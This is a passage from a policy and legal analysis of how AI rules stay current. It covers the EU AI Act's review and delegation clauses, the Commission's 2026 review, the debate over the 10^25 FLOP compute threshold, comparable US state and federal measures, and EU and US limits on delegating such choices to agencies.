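The review clause has little force once the review is finished. The Commission must propose amendments only "if necessary", it alone decides whether they are, and it has no deadline for proposing them. EU lawmakers normally act on a Commission proposal, so the Commission both assesses the problem and controls the main way to fix it. Under a sunset clause, it would have to propose something or let the law lapse.

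The yearly check also omits the chapter on general-purpose models, probably the part of the Act that technology will outdate soonest. The first scheduled review that clearly covers that chapter is due in August 2029, five years after the Act came into force. California's SB 53, by contrast, provides for a yearly review of its definitions. The Commission can change the EU's training threshold between reviews, but Article 112 doesn't require it to consider every year whether to do so.

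### The first yearly review

The European Commission's first yearly check was due in August 2025. In March 2026 the Commission planned to finish in April, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. It adopted the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), COM(2026) 234, on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late.

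The Commission first set tests for changing each list. It would consider a new ban only if a practice undermined EU values or fundamental rights, the existing bans didn't cover it, and other EU laws left a gap. It would add a high-risk use only if the use fell within one of the eight areas and was at least as risky as the uses already listed.

It then gathered three kinds of evidence. In May and June 2025 it asked member states, through subgroups of the AI Board, whether the bans and the high-risk list needed changing. Most of those present saw no need to change the bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many also saw no need to change the list, and seven confirmed that in writing. They usually said it was too early to know.

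A public consultation in June and July 2025 drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% of respondents suggested new bans, and around 20% suggested additions to the high-risk list. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the relevant question as satisfied with the current lists, so these figures probably understate how many respondents would have wanted changes if they had considered the question.

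The Commission's evidence included all 3,791 AI incidents that the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor recorded between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. The Commission sorted them by which part of the Act, if any, would deal with them. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. About 10% involved products such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles, which the Act covers separately. Around 30%, or some 1,100 incidents, deserved closer study. Roughly two-thirds of these concerned actual or possible bans, and the rest high-risk areas.

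This was a reasonable way to look for gaps, but the data were poor. The OECD's monitor uses AI to collect incidents, mostly from news coverage, and gives only brief summaries. Many incidents happened outside Europe. The Commission couldn't always tell which rule would apply, so it reported most of its findings in phrases like "a considerable number" instead of figures. The data were also nearly a year old when the report came out.

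The Commission found one potential gap in the Act's existing bans, which cover AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. It concluded that these bans didn't apply to systems that make fake sexual images of real people, because such systems don't manipulate the people depicted into doing anything. The same reasoning applied to systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

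It put many other things on a list to watch, including:

- therapy chatbots and AI companions
- emotion recognition in migration control
- AI-assisted scams
- systems that landlords use to screen tenants
- AI in debt collection
- political disinformation.

One member state had asked whether therapy chatbots should count as high-risk. The Commission replied that most would not fit any current high-risk use, but that medical device law and the existing bans might cover the worst of them, so it would collect more evidence first.

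For most of these topics, the Commission recommended continued monitoring. It encouraged national authorities to note harms that the lists miss, and promised to collect data more systematically before the next review, which was due later in 2026. It proposed no amendment in the report.

Some of this caution came from the clause's timing. The first yearly review was due a year after the Act came into force, but the bans had applied only since February 2025, and the rules on enforcing them were due to start in August 2026. The high-risk rules had not started. Now that Parliament and the Council have postponed those rules, the next reviews will also have to assess the list of high-risk uses before anyone has complied with the rules for them. It would have been better to count the year for each list from the date its rules began to apply, and to allow an earlier review if serious harms emerged.

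### Did the review lead to the ban on intimate images?

The July 2026 ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent also covers child sexual abuse material. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the list of bans "is to be kept under review" under Article 112. The timing suggests that the review clause did not work as intended, although the preamble makes it look as if it had.

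The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the Act. By March 2026, lawmakers and national governments were pushing to add an explicit ban on sexual deepfakes. The Commission told Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the lawmakers, that the existing bans did not cover them. On 7 May, negotiators reached a political agreement that included the new ban (digitalGOV, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review*, 2026). The Commission adopted its review 13 days later. Parliament and the Council then completed the law, which is dated 8 July.

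So the published report can't have prompted the agreement. The analysis behind it may have helped, since the Commission's letter in March reached the same legal conclusion, and a new ban would have been harder to argue for if the Commission had maintained that the old ones were sufficient. But the legislators cited the duty to review, not the review itself, and justified the ban by the spread of "nudification" apps. The simplest explanation, though speculative, is that political pressure arose when a bill was already in progress.

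If the review had arrived on time, about three months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the Commission could have included the ban in its draft. Instead, Parliament and the Council agreed on a correction before the review's findings were published. This counts against the third premise of the argument for delegation, that legislatures can't correct rules in time, but only slightly, because a bill on the same law was already open. The Omnibus took less than eight months from the Commission's proposal to the final law, and the ban might have taken much longer as a separate proposal.

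The ban can also adapt slightly without further amendment. A company may not sell a system that is meant to produce such images. It also may not sell one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Companies will therefore need better filters as the state of the art improves.

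### The five-year term on the Commission's powers

Article 97 of the Act gives the Commission the power to adopt delegated acts, including acts that change the high-risk list, for five years from 1 August 2024. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, it renews automatically for further five-year terms unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before a term ends. For the first term, the deadline to object is around the start of May 2029. The Commission must report on how it has used the power at least nine months before the term ends, which for the first term is around the start of November 2028. The Omnibus gave the Commission two new powers on the same terms, but their first five-year term began when the Omnibus came into force.

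The power continues if nobody acts, so this is not a sunset clause as defined above. It is closer to a review clause with a veto attached. The veto adds little, because Parliament or the Council can already revoke the power at any time. The five-year term does add a report and a date on which someone might reconsider the power.

Still, this is stronger than an ordinary review clause. Either Parliament or the Council can end the delegated power alone, whereas repealing part of the Act would require both to agree, normally on a proposal from the Commission. Delegated acts already in force would remain valid after a revocation, so the rules would stay as the Commission had left them.

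The Commission's duty to check the high-risk list and the list of bans every year lasts only until the end of the period of delegation. If Parliament or the Council let the delegated power run out, the Commission would lose its ability to update the high-risk list and its yearly duty to ask whether that list needed updating. It would also lose its yearly duty to check the bans, even though it has never been able to change them by delegated act. The reviews due every four years would remain.

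### A provision that does expire

The Omnibus contains at least one true expiry date. Some high-risk products need a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to test products against EU rules. Bodies already approved under some other product laws may, under certain conditions, check high-risk AI systems for 18 months after the Omnibus came into force. After that, they will need approval under the AI Act itself. They can apply for it at any time, and the deadline should push them to do so.

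This is what Gersen calls stopgap legislation, a temporary rule that applies until a permanent arrangement is ready. Lawmakers can be confident about such an expiry date because they know what should replace the rule, but they would be less confident about a date for frontier model rules, since nobody knows what models will be able to do by then or whether the replacement will be ready. The stopgap's expiry also covers a narrow power to certify products and would not remove any duties that protect the public.

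### A weak rule and a needless rule

Sunset and review clauses do different things when a rule turns out to be a mistake. A rule can be too weak or too heavy, and the Omnibus contains an example of each. The list of bans was too weak because it missed intimate-image generators. The duty on AI literacy was arguably too heavy. The original Act required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Parliament and the Council decided that this didn't suit all companies and was a particular burden on small ones, so companies now have to take measures to support literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

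Under a review clause, the weak list of bans stays in force while lawmakers argue about improving it, so people remain protected from the harms it covers. But opponents of a stronger list get what they want if lawmakers fail to agree. If the bans had instead expired in February 2027, two years after they began to apply, lawmakers would have had to reopen the list by then and could have added the missing ban. But companies that disliked the ban on emotion recognition at work could have demanded its removal in exchange for renewing the rest. If the talks had collapsed, all the bans would have ended. A sunset clause can therefore help to strengthen a weak rule, but only if its supporters can accept the risk of losing the whole rule.

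A sunset clause has the advantage over a review clause when a rule is needless. A two-year sunset would have ended the literacy duty in February 2027 unless a majority wanted to keep it. Article 112 did not require a specific review of the duty, and the first general review would have come in 2029. The Omnibus, an ordinary law, softened the duty before either date, about 17 months after it began to apply. Sunsets don't reliably remove needless rules either, because the people who benefit from a rule will lobby to renew it. Compliance consultants could do this, and so could large companies whose smaller rivals struggle with the costs. Congress's treatment of the jobs credit illustrates the risk.

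Which clause does less damage depends mainly on how likely the rule is to be good and how much each kind of mistake costs. For simplicity, suppose that lawmakers make the right decision whenever they manage to act. A review clause then does harm when the rule is bad and they fail to repeal it, and a sunset clause does harm when the rule is good and they fail to renew it. The expected harm is

review: (1 − g)(1 − p)B

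sunset: g(1 − q)G

where g is the probability that the rule is good, B is the cost of keeping a bad rule, G is the cost of losing a good one, and p and q are the chances that lawmakers act under a review and under a sunset. Expiry forces the issue onto the agenda, so q should be higher than p.

Suppose that lawmakers think a safety rule is 70% likely to be good, that losing a good rule would cost three times as much as keeping a bad one, and that they act after one review in five. The review clause then has an expected cost of 0.24B, where B is the cost of keeping a bad rule. The sunset clause has a lower expected cost only if lawmakers renew a good rule more than about 89% of the time. If they think the rule is only 30% likely to be good, and the two mistakes cost the same, the sunset clause is better however rarely they act.

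## Giving an agency the power to change a threshold

Expiry dates and reviews both rely on future legislators to act. Legislators who doubt that their successors will do so can let an agency change the rule instead. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change its training-compute threshold, which makes it a good test of the third premise of the argument for delegation, that legislatures cannot correct rules in time. So far the evidence seems to count against that premise. Parliament and the Council finished a law amending the Act in July 2026. The Commission had been discussing a new threshold since at least mid-2025, but by late November 2026 it had not changed the number.

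### What Article 51 requires

A general-purpose model falls into the Act's systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are supposed to judge with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It bases this decision on criteria listed in an annex, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of business users in the EU.

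Crossing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption about a model's capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that the model will, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can therefore correct for a wrong threshold one model at a time. If the threshold is too low, developers of harmless models have to argue that their models pose no such risk, and if it is too high, the Commission has to find the dangerous models below it without being notified.

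Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary", so that it reflects the state of the art. The Commission may also add benchmarks and indicators. The word "shall" makes amending the threshold a duty, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and the Act sets no date, number of models or test result that would determine this.

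The Act's two examples of relevant developments also leave open whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but more efficient hardware makes larger training runs affordable, which can be a reason to raise it.

A fixed date would make the duty easier to enforce. An EU law on biocides gave the Commission until December 2013 to adopt delegated acts setting scientific criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. Without a date, a government that sued over the AI threshold would first have to persuade the court that a change had become necessary.

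### How a delegated act becomes law

Article 97, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure* reproduces in its amended form, sets out the steps:

1. The Commission consults experts whom each member state has chosen. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
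3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
4. The act comes into force if neither objects. It can do so sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

Parliament and the Council can block the Commission's act but cannot rewrite it. Blocking it is also hard, because Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720 votes, and the Council needs a qualified majority. If neither objects, the act takes effect.

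In principle, this is much faster than ordinary legislation. If the Commission adopted a new threshold in early December 2026, it would normally take effect in early March 2027, or in June if Parliament or the Council wanted more time. But these time limits apply only after the Commission has adopted the act, and the Commission has no deadline for deciding whether to start.

### Two changes to the same law

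The Commission has taken a long time to decide. In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief national governments in September on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Some independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision and wanted developers to have a way to rebut the presumption.

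In October 2025 the Commission's science service published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study it had requested from outside experts. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They thought the existing threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and that regulators would do better to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced.

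The Commission's plans for 2026 are less clear. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal Commission note from February put off the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. But the headline of LexisNexis' summary of the same note, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

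The rules for these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). In late November, the Commission's online text of the Act still gave the threshold as 10^25.

Over the same period, the Digital Omnibus went from proposal to law in under eight months. The Commission announced its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the signed regulation is dated 8 July. By December 2026, about 15 months had passed since the planned briefing on the threshold.

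This is one comparison, and the Omnibus may have been unusually quick. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The Omnibus also had a deadline, because the high-risk rules would have started to apply in August 2026 if legislators had not postponed them. Nothing comparable happens if the Commission leaves the threshold alone, so the deadline may explain the difference in speed better than which body was responsible. If so, the third premise is too simple, because legislatures can correct a rule quickly when delay has visible consequences, and agencies can be slow without that pressure.

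The Commission may also have had good reasons to wait. A threshold that is too low mostly causes unnecessary paperwork, and developers can contest it. Raising it just as enforcement began would have exempted some companies from duties at the request of governments that wanted to help their own firms. The experts advising the Commission were also unsure. Erben and colleagues wrote that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

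Delegation may even have made Parliament and the Council less likely to act. They could have changed the threshold in the Omnibus but did not, perhaps because the Act had already given that job to the Commission. This is speculative, but it is a possible drawback of delegating a power that the agency may not use.

### Who can change the number in American law

American lawmakers have tried several answers to the same question. All four measures below began with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

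| Measure | Who could change the threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | The Secretary of Commerce | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | A state agency, by yearly regulations | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as finally amended | The legislature | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

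President Biden's executive order required companies to report large training runs to the federal government. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models were covered and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The executive can change a rule of this kind without Congress, which also lets the next president abolish it.

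The Biden administration's rules on exporting AI technology were also short-lived. Published in January 2025, they set a threshold of 10^26 training operations for the models they controlled, which the Commerce Department could adjust. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rules.

SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue new compute thresholds every year from 2027, with the approval of a nine-member board. The bill would initially have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. If the agency missed the deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force. The dollar figures would have risen automatically with inflation, which economists already measure, but the bill relied on the agency's judgement for compute, because AI developers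 were changing how much they used.

SB 53, its successor, originally let the state's Attorney General update the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power before passing the bill. Instead, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027. A bill that followed the first recommendations would normally take effect in January 2028. If the compute used for the largest models keeps growing at its recent rate, it will be four or five times higher by then.

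The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are sensible, but they favour measures such as compute and revenue over capability tests, which can only be run once the model exists.

New York's RAISE Act originally based its threshold on how much a company spent on computing power. After negotiations with Governor Hochul, legislators amended it to follow SB 53, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. Such an office can settle details like the form of an incident report, but an agency generally cannot change a number in a statute unless the statute allows it.

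The two American laws that survived leave their thresholds to the legislature. This makes the thresholds harder for a governor or an agency to weaken, but also harder to correct.

### How many models cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, ran a simulation 1,000 times to estimate how quickly fixed thresholds would go out of date. They expected the total computing power available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go to training published models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training share among models of different sizes following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when most compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

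The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Models ever released above 10^25 | Models ever released above 10^26 | New models that year within tenfold of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

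Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would cut the median forecast for 2026 from 77 covered models to 24. But the higher threshold would cover 81 models by the end of 2028, so the list would return to its earlier length in about two years.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run rises fourfold when every developer uses four times as much compute, so the number of new models above it stays about the same. That number depends on how many companies can train models close to the largest in size. The forecast of about 15 such models a year happens to fit Erben and colleagues' target of 10 to 20.

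These counts are not the same as the number of models the Act regulates. Some Chinese models may never be available in Europe, and it was unclear whether video generators counted as general-purpose. But a company that modifies someone else's model may have duties of its own, which would add to the total.

The forecast is also difficult to check against 2026, because a dependable public count for this year is hard to find. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it can't rule out. A total between 33 and 55 at that point fits the forecast of 32 to 64 by the end of 2025, but it doesn't show whether 77 was right for 2026.

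Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but its cautious and aggressive scenarios gave about 10 and 80. Erben and colleagues' projections for the number above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ran from 25 to 2,007, a range so wide that it would be little help to a regulator deciding how many staff to hire.

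Developers often don't publish the figures needed for a good count. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. Its estimates of compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Commission should know more because developers have to notify it, but outsiders can't easily check whether it is right to leave the threshold unchanged.

### Why a different number may not help

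Training compute was a good proxy for ability when developers improved models mainly through pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Three changes have weakened the link between compute and ability.

Developers now do more work after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on this later work, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and a fifth of its total for post-training, the total is 10^25 FLOP. The Act counts the post-training compute, which adds only 25% to the pre-training figure but may make the model much more capable, able to solve problems that the pre-trained one couldn't.

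Compute used for reasoning at run time doesn't count toward the threshold. Under Recital 111 of the Act, cumulative compute counts only what is used to improve a model before deployment. If a developer lets a model think about a question for an hour instead of a minute, its answers may improve, but its training compute stays the same. The model could therefore become more dangerous without getting closer to the threshold.

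The third change is efficiency gains. Lowering the threshold to keep up with them would also cover many old models. In 2023, Kumar and Manning's data contained four models above 10^25 FLOP and 19 above 10^24.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore reduce the burden on developers of older and weaker models, but it wouldn't catch a small model that has become dangerous through clever training. Catching such a model requires designation or a different test.

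Whether a system crosses a threshold also depends on how regulators count compute. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one system. Adding up their compute gives 10^26 FLOP, while counting only the largest gives 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest, because the combination mostly reuses abilities that its parts already have, but they admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. The two methods differ by a factor of ten, which is as large as the change they propose to the threshold.

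Still, compute remains useful for finding the companies at the frontier. Erben and colleagues thought compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept improving the same base models with later training that used little compute, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this. Poleg's chart *Frontier training compute*, built on Epoch's data, shows that the largest training runs were still growing exponentially in August 2026. Companies would be unlikely to keep paying for larger runs if the extra compute no longer improved their models.

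### Alternatives to a number that someone must update

A threshold that moves with the largest training run would need no agency decision, but it makes every developer's duties depend on what one company does. Epoch's list includes estimates for 25 models. The largest is xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold of one-tenth would be 4.6 × 10^25, and five of the other 24 models would cross it. Without Grok-3, the largest would be Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at an estimated 1.5 × 10^26, and 18 of the 24 would cross the threshold. (This treats the list as a snapshot, whereas a real rule would probably apply to each model as its developer trained it.)

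Developers would also find it hard to plan around a threshold that a competitor could move. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies might time their disclosure of large training runs to influence the threshold. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing it for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of the period. This would help with planning, but a training run takes two to six months, so a developer could start below the threshold and finish above it. The rule could also stop covering a model whose abilities hadn't changed, just because someone had trained a larger one.

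Automatic indexing, a fixed schedule of yearly increases, avoids the dependence on one company, but the result depends on the starting date. If the EU threshold had risen four- to fivefold a year since August 2024, when the Act came into force, it would now be about 2.5 to 4.3 × 10^26. If the increases had started from the political deal in December 2023, it would be at least 6.4 × 10^26, more than Epoch's estimate for Grok-3.

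Erben and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that the regulator publish a non-binding range for future thresholds but keep the final decision. This is less mechanical but gives companies some warning. They also suggest allowing emergency changes to thresholds after unexpected breakthroughs. They prefer a permanent expert body that monitors the evidence continuously to a committee that meets on fixed dates.

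Capability tests measure what legislators care about more directly than compute does. The AI Act already allows them, since it puts a model with high-impact capabilities in the systemic-risk class regardless of its compute. But a developer can estimate compute one to three weeks before pre-training starts, and can only test the finished model months later. General benchmarks are also poor measures of any one dangerous ability. Regulators could keep compute as a filter and use test results to decide which models carry the heavier duties, but they would still miss small, dangerous models unless they also tested some below the threshold.

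Another option is to regulate companies by size. SB 53 applies some duties to everyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations, and adds others, such as publishing a safety framework, for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Accountants already measure revenue, and unlike compute, it doesn't become an outdated measure as algorithms improve. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A well-funded start-up could train a powerful model before it had anything to sell, and if it also stayed below the compute threshold, SB 53's duties for frontier developers wouldn't apply to it.

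A regulator can use the number of users to judge a different kind of risk. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study in the collection from the Commission's science service, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. It points out that bias matters more when many people rely on the same model. Measuring reach would be little use, though, against a model that helps one person make a weapon.

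A trigger could instead make the agency decide. For example, once twenty models had crossed the threshold, the law could give the Commission six months to either change it or publish its reasons for keeping it. The Act already requires the Commission to keep a public list of systemic-risk models, which it could use for the count. Companies could distort the count by releasing more or fewer models, and twenty is an arbitrary figure. But the Commission would have to decide, and it would still use its own judgement about where to set the threshold. Epoch counts 24 models that had crossed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, so this trigger would have required a decision by mid-2025, before the duties for these models began to apply in August.

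## Legal limits on delegated power

Even if a trigger forced the Commission to act, the Commission would still choose which companies the law covers, and constitutions limit how much of that choice a legislature can delegate. In the EU, the main question is whether the matter is too important to delegate. American courts almost never find a matter too important to delegate, but they increasingly require Congress to say clearly what it has delegated.

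### Essential elements in EU law

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which the think tank cep quotes in a commentary, allows a law to give the Commission the power to supplement or amend "certain non-essential elements" of that law. The law must explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and the essential elements must stay in the law itself.

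The Commission's power under the AI Act to change the training threshold seems to meet the formal conditions. Article 51(3) states what the Commission may change and why, and the power lasts for renewable five-year terms. Whether the threshold is essential is less clear, because Article 290 doesn't define the word and the courts have had to.

One of the main cases concerned rules that the Council adopted in 2010 under a power in the EU's border code. The rules let guards on sea patrols stop and search ships, seize the people on board and take them to another country. Parliament sued, and in 2012 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the rules. The Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice of 5 September 2012* (2012), a note by its legal service, gives the court's two reasons for finding that the rules covered essential matters. First, deciding what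 guards may do means weighing conflicting interests, which is a political choice for the legislature. Second, the powers interfered with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved. Courts must judge what is essential from objective factors, so legislators can't settle the question by labelling something non-essential.

In *Autriche c. Commission* (2025), the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, was more permissive. Austria asked it to annul a delegated act that classified some nuclear and gas projects as sustainable investments, arguing that the legislature had to decide on nuclear power because the question was political and divided the member states. The court replied that the legislature had already set the environmental objectives, the general criteria for sustainability and the requirements for the technical tests. The legislature had also made a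 political choice by excluding only electricity from solid fossil fuels and leaving other technologies open. Article 290 reserves essential matters for legislation, but a controversial matter is not necessarily essential. The court added that legislators did not need to list every technology, since such a list would go out of date. Austria later decided to appeal, according to Vienna.at's *Gas and Nuclear Power Classified as Sustainable*.

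### Is a compute threshold essential?

The 10^25 FLOP figure is probably not essential under the General Court's reasoning. Parliament and the Council decided that the most capable general-purpose models should carry extra duties, and they defined those duties and the capabilities that count as "high-impact". The figure only creates a presumption, which the developer can contest.

There is a reasonable case that the number is essential, because whoever sets it weighs conflicting interests. A higher number frees some companies from duties that protect the public, and a lower one imposes costs on companies whose models may be harmless. But almost any number in a regulation favours somebody, and if that were enough to make it essential, the Commission could hardly adopt delegated acts at all.

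The argument from fundamental rights looks weaker. Austria argued that the sustainability criteria interfered with property rights and the freedom to run a business, but the General Court found that Austria hadn't proved the serious effects it claimed. An AI developer could probably prove more, since crossing the threshold brings direct legal duties. But a duty to test a model interferes with rights much less than seizing people at sea does. Nobody has been able to challenge a new threshold in court, because the Commission hasn't adopted one.

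Switching to a different measure would be riskier for the Commission, and how much riskier would depend on the measure. Article 51(3) lets it add benchmarks and indicators, so adding a capability test alongside the compute threshold would be fairly safe. Replacing compute with a test is less clearly within the wording, though it would still serve the Act's aim of finding the most capable models. A revenue threshold like SB 53's would base the duties on a company's size instead of what its model can do. That looks like a new political choice, which would probably require an amendment by Parliament and the Council.

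The method of counting can matter as much as the number. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on the supervisory fees that Meta and TikTok owed under the EU's law on online platforms. The fees depended on how many users each service had, and the Commission had set out its counting method in the decisions themselves. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the method was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it by delegated act. (The method was essential to calculating the fee. It was not essential in the sense of Article 290, or the Commission could not have adopted it even by delegated act.)

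The ruling rests on the wording of the platform law, so it may not apply to AI. But the Commission's method for counting training compute is set out in non-binding guidelines, and the choice of method can change a system's total tenfold. A developer just over the threshold could therefore argue that the method should have been set in binding rules.

### Three American doctrines

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give away its power to legislate, but it can give an agency discretion. The US Supreme Court has used the same basic test for this since 1928, which is whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy for the agency to pursue and boundaries on its authority. The test is lenient in practice. *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), a Harvard Law Review comment, notes that the court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both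 times in 1935. One of those statutes let the president ban shipments of petroleum products without any criterion for when to do so. Since then the court has upheld instructions as loose as regulating in the "public interest".

In the US Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six of the nine justices kept this test. American phone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The statute describes the subsidised service as an "evolving level" that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must set periodically as technology advances. The challengers said this let the agency redefine the programme however it liked. The majority answered that a fixed definition, such as a landline in every home, would have become obsolete long ago, and that the agency could still fund only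 services that were essential, widely used and affordable.

The ruling supports letting an agency keep the definition of a frontier model up to date, because it upholds a definition that Congress meant to change with technology. The justices also rejected the idea that a statute that raises money must contain a numerical limit, pointing out that a cap of $5 trillion would satisfy such a rule but hardly constrain the agency. By the same logic, a law on frontier models would probably benefit more from clear criteria than from a minimum and maximum number of FLOP.

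In the same ruling, the court allowed a private company to calculate the figures that determine what phone companies pay, because the FCC makes the final decision. An AI agency could therefore ask an industry body or independent testers to recommend a threshold, as long as it kept the power to reject their advice. By contrast, in 1936 the court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry.

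The more power Congress delegates, the more guidance it must provide. An agency needs very little guidance to define a "country elevator" (a type of grain store), but much more to set rules that affect the whole economy. Rules for frontier models might have been close to the first case in 2020, but they are probably moving towards the second.

The Supreme Court seems to be losing interest in a stricter nondelegation rule, the law blog Notice & Comment argues, perhaps because courts now control agencies mainly through two other doctrines. One comes from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Before that decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Now they decide on the best reading themselves, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

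*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, by Charlie Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, uses a dispute over motors as an example. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined "small electric motors", a term in a federal statute, as those between a quarter of a horsepower and three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. The department won in 2011 because the statute was ambiguous and the department's definition was reasonable. Today a court would probably choose whichever of the two definitions fitted the statute better. The department would have been much safer if Congress had expressly told it to define the term.

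The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims authority over a matter of great economic or political significance. It affects how judges interpret a statute, whereas the nondelegation doctrine can make the statute itself unconstitutional. According to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, defining "frontier AI" could plausibly count as a major question in some settings.

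All these limits apply to Congress and federal agencies. State constitutions determine what the legislatures of California and New York can delegate.

### Two drafts of a federal definition

Suppose that Congress wants the Secretary of Commerce to keep a definition of "frontier model" up to date. It could delegate the number expressly, with criteria:

> "Frontier model" means a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with another amount that the Secretary sets by regulation. The Secretary shall review the amount every year and set it so that the definition covers models that match the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Secretary shall consider gains in efficiency, the number of developers covered and evidence of severe risk to the public.

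Or it could rely on a general power to make rules:

> "Frontier model" means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Secretary may issue regulations necessary to carry out this Act.

Both drafts would probably survive a nondelegation challenge, since the Supreme Court has allowed broad delegations. Their differences appear when the Secretary uses the power.

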